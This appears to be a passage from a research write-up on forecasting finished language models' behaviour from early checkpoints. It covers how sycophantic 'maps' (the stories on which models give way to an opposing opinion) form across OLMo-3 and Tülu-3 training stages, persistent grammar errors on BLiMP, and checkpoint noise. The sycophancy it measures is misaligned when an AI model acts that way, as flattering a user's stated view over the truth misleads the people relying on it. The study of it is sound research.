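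The table shows how well four kinds of model predict a finished model's map for opposing opinions. A sibling is a model built from the same base with different post-training. Tülu-3 is another assistant built from Llama-3.1.

| Finished model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
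| OLMo-3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu-3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu-3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Noise in the finished models' maps can't explain the low scores in the first column, since the later checkpoints predict the same maps well. Results on 240 factual claims were similar.

### Other models and other routes

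Across 29 training histories, the base model's map had a median score of 0.03 and never more than 0.31. Each score combines 13 ways of putting pressure on the model. Average sycophancy was easier to forecast. It changed by a median of 11 percentage points between the base and the finished model, which is the typical error of a last-value forecast. The direction of the change varied, and the base model's average alone isn't enough to predict it.

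The timing differed between model families. Apertus v1 8B showed little sycophancy until fine-tuning, which raised the effect of an opposing opinion from 10 to 27 points. K2-Horizon 3.7B was sycophantic from its first public checkpoint. Its map was unusually stable in the later part of pretraining, with a typical score of 0.60 between neighboring checkpoints, but it still predicted little about the finished model. In OLMo-2 32B, most of the final map formed during reinforcement learning.

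Five versions of OLMo-3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning on example answers. For these, the base model's map scored from 0.33 to 0.94 when plain labels marked the speakers, and from 0.05 to 0.76 in the models' own chat format. Early evidence can therefore still hold after post-training, at least without that fine-tuning, but the scores vary too widely for a forecaster to rely on it.

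Adding the base model's internal activations helped only a little, raising the score by 0.07 for the two finished 7B versions and by 0.17 to 0.18 for the 32B versions. Activations from unrelated models also raised the scores, so part of the gain probably comes from the stories themselves. Induction has a component that forms before it, but nobody has found a similar precursor for these maps.

In the most practical test, Huang and Cai compared the 48 stories on which the finished Tülu-3 70B gave way most with the 48 on which an earlier checkpoint did. The 48 from the checkpoint after preference optimization included 90% of the finished model's, compared with 50% for a sibling and 20% for a random choice. This is a genuine last-value forecast because it involves no fitting to the finished model, but it is short-range because only reinforcement learning remained.

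Huang and Cai had only one run of each post-training recipe, so they can't separate the recipe's effect from chance. Chance may matter here, as it did when Liu, Xie and colleagues made a tiny change to a small model's weights. If two runs of the same recipe also produced different maps, even a forecaster who knew the recipe couldn't predict the map from the base model.

### Grammatical errors that form early and stay

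Some behavior does persist from early in training. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model on 100 million words and tracked its grasp of grammar over 30,800 training steps. They used BLiMP, a test with 67 categories of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other breaks a rule.

Their measure is *perplexity*, the exponential of a sentence's average loss per token, which is high when the model finds a sentence improbable. For each category and checkpoint, they calculated

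gap = ln(total perplexity of the good sentences) − ln(total perplexity of the bad ones)

A positive gap means that the model prefers the bad sentences. Judged by the average gap over the first 30% of checkpoints and over the last 30%, the model preferred the good sentences in both periods in 34 categories and the bad sentences in both periods in 24. In 9 categories it preferred the bad sentences early and the good ones late, and no category changed in the other direction.

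Manna and colleagues sorted these categories after the fact, but we can use their counts to score simple forecasts. Predicting that every early preference will last is right for 58 of the 67 categories (87%), while predicting a correct final preference everywhere is right for 43 (64%). Early correct preferences were the more reliable sign, since all 34 lasted, while 9 of the 33 early errors disappeared.

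The errors were concentrated in certain kinds of rule, as these counts from the paper's lists show:

| Kind of rule | Categories | Wrong early | Wrong late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of a sentence a question can ask about | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Where words such as "ever" can appear | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Agreement between words such as "this" and their nouns | 8 | 3 | 0 |

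To date a preference, Manna and colleagues used a *CUSUM* method, which tries every checkpoint t as the dividing point and picks the one with the largest value of

|average gap after t − average gap up to t|

Suppose the gaps at six checkpoints are 0, 0.1, 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. Splitting them after the third gives averages of 0.03 and 0.53, a difference of 0.50. No other split gives a difference above 0.40, so the method places the change at the third checkpoint.

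CUSUM put the average date at about step 5,500 for lasting errors, 7,400 for lasting correct preferences and 20,400 for late corrections. These dates are uncertain because a second method put all three averages between steps 6,200 and 7,000. The two methods sometimes disagreed widely about a single category, giving steps 350 and 9,750 for one rule about questions. Manna and colleagues preferred CUSUM partly because it separated the groups more clearly. Both methods need the complete record, so a forecaster at step 6,000 could not have used either to tell that a lasting preference had just formed.

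Manna and colleagues suspect that the errors start when the model relies mostly on pairs of neighboring words. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but in a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. A model that learned such frequencies first would prefer the ungrammatical sentence, and the evidence against that preference would come later and be weaker.

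Manna and colleagues judged that this explanation fits 12 of the 24 lasting errors and fails for 2. They set aside the other 10 because the preference was too weak or the sentences made a poor comparison. For example, one category compares "Robert has saluted" with the ungrammatical "Robert has gone to", whose words are much more common. The explanation also fits 30 of the 34 lasting correct preferences. However, they made these judgments by hand after seeing the results and had not yet tested the explanation with a word-pair model.

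More training might also correct some of the errors. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested models with 3 billion parameters on BLiMP after training on 10 to 21 billion tokens. The models did worst on questions and on words such as "ever", but even there they gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 58% to 72% of pairs on average.

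### Checkpoints from unfinished runs

Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, and a model often improves noticeably as its training steps get smaller. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) warn in *EvoLM* that a checkpoint from the middle of a run, which has not had this improvement, may therefore perform worse than a finished model that has read the same amount of text. A forecaster who compares the two would underestimate the checkpoint.

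In one long run of ordinary pretraining by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the average score on ten benchmarks rose 1.2 points between 63 and 84 billion tokens. It then rose 2.7 points over the last 16 billion, which included the reduction in the learning rate. On another data set the gains were 1.5 and 1.6 points, so the jump isn't always obvious.

Qi and colleagues avoided the problem by training more than 100 models from scratch, each with a complete learning rate schedule, and studying only the final checkpoints. This takes a lot of compute. Training separate models on 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 billion tokens uses 620 billion tokens in total, almost twice as many as a single 320-billion-token run with checkpoints.

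Even a properly finished model can be a poor guide to one trained on more data. Qi and colleagues gave models of two sizes the same further training on math and compared their accuracy on math problems:

| Tokens in initial pretraining | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| 160 billion | 12.8% | 22.0% |

Someone who compared the models at 80 billion tokens would have had no reason to choose the larger one.

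### Noise in a single checkpoint

A score can also fluctuate between checkpoints by more than the effect a forecaster is looking for. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, mainly of nested brackets, makes pretraining more effective. They compared models with and without the warm-up in 12 combinations of model size and training data, and trained each model for 10,000 steps.

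In one combination, the warm-up seemed to raise the BLiMP score by 2.93 points at step 10,000. But the difference averaged −0.28 points over six checkpoints from step 5,000 on, and the model with the warm-up scored higher at only two of the six. When Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced the last checkpoint with the average, the sign of the BLiMP difference changed in 6 of the 12 combinations. The sign of the difference in the average score on ten other benchmarks did not change in any combination.

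The smaller number may be wrong for the finished model. Step 10,000 is the only one of the six checkpoints at which the learning rate had finished falling, so part of the difference between 2.93 and −0.28 could be real. Averaging reduces noise, but it also describes the model at a slightly earlier stage of training. Repeating the run with different random seeds is a better check. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this with three seeds for another combination, and the warm-up's effect ranged from −0.3 to 0.9 points on BLiMP but only from 1.7 to 1.9 on the other benchmarks.

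A much longer run shows how large the swings can be. These are the scores of one model with 3 billion parameters that had received the warm-up:

| Tokens read | 21 billion | 42 billion | 63 billion | 84 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 80.8% | 81.0% | 75.9% | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| Average of ten other benchmarks | 51.0% | 53.9% | 55.2% | 56.8% | 59.1% |

A forecast that the BLiMP score would stay where it was at 84 billion tokens would have missed the final score by 15 points. In a similar run on other data, the score fell by 7 points at 42 billion tokens and had recovered by 63 billion. The fall at the end of the first run may also have been temporary, in which case its final score was unusual.

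### What seems to make early evidence informative

These few studies suggest that an early checkpoint is most informative when the kind of training doesn't change afterward. Manna and colleagues' model was trained on the same kind of text throughout, and most of its early preferences lasted. OLMo-3 7B's map was stable just before a new pretraining stage began, then changed almost completely. But a change in training doesn't always erase early behavior. Maze agents kept goals that their second stage of training no longer rewarded.

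Early evidence may also be more reliable when something that stays in the data, such as the frequency of common word pairs, causes the behavior. Forecasting a broad average also seems safer than forecasting a detailed pattern. For example, the amount of sycophancy carried over from base models better than the list of stories that triggered it, and an average of ten benchmarks was steadier than a grammar score.

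All of this is inferred from studies that differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Manna and colleagues tested only which of two sentences a model preferred overall in each category, and that preference can stay the same through changes that would greatly alter a detailed map. A fairer comparison would measure grammar and sycophancy at the same checkpoints, score both the same way, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
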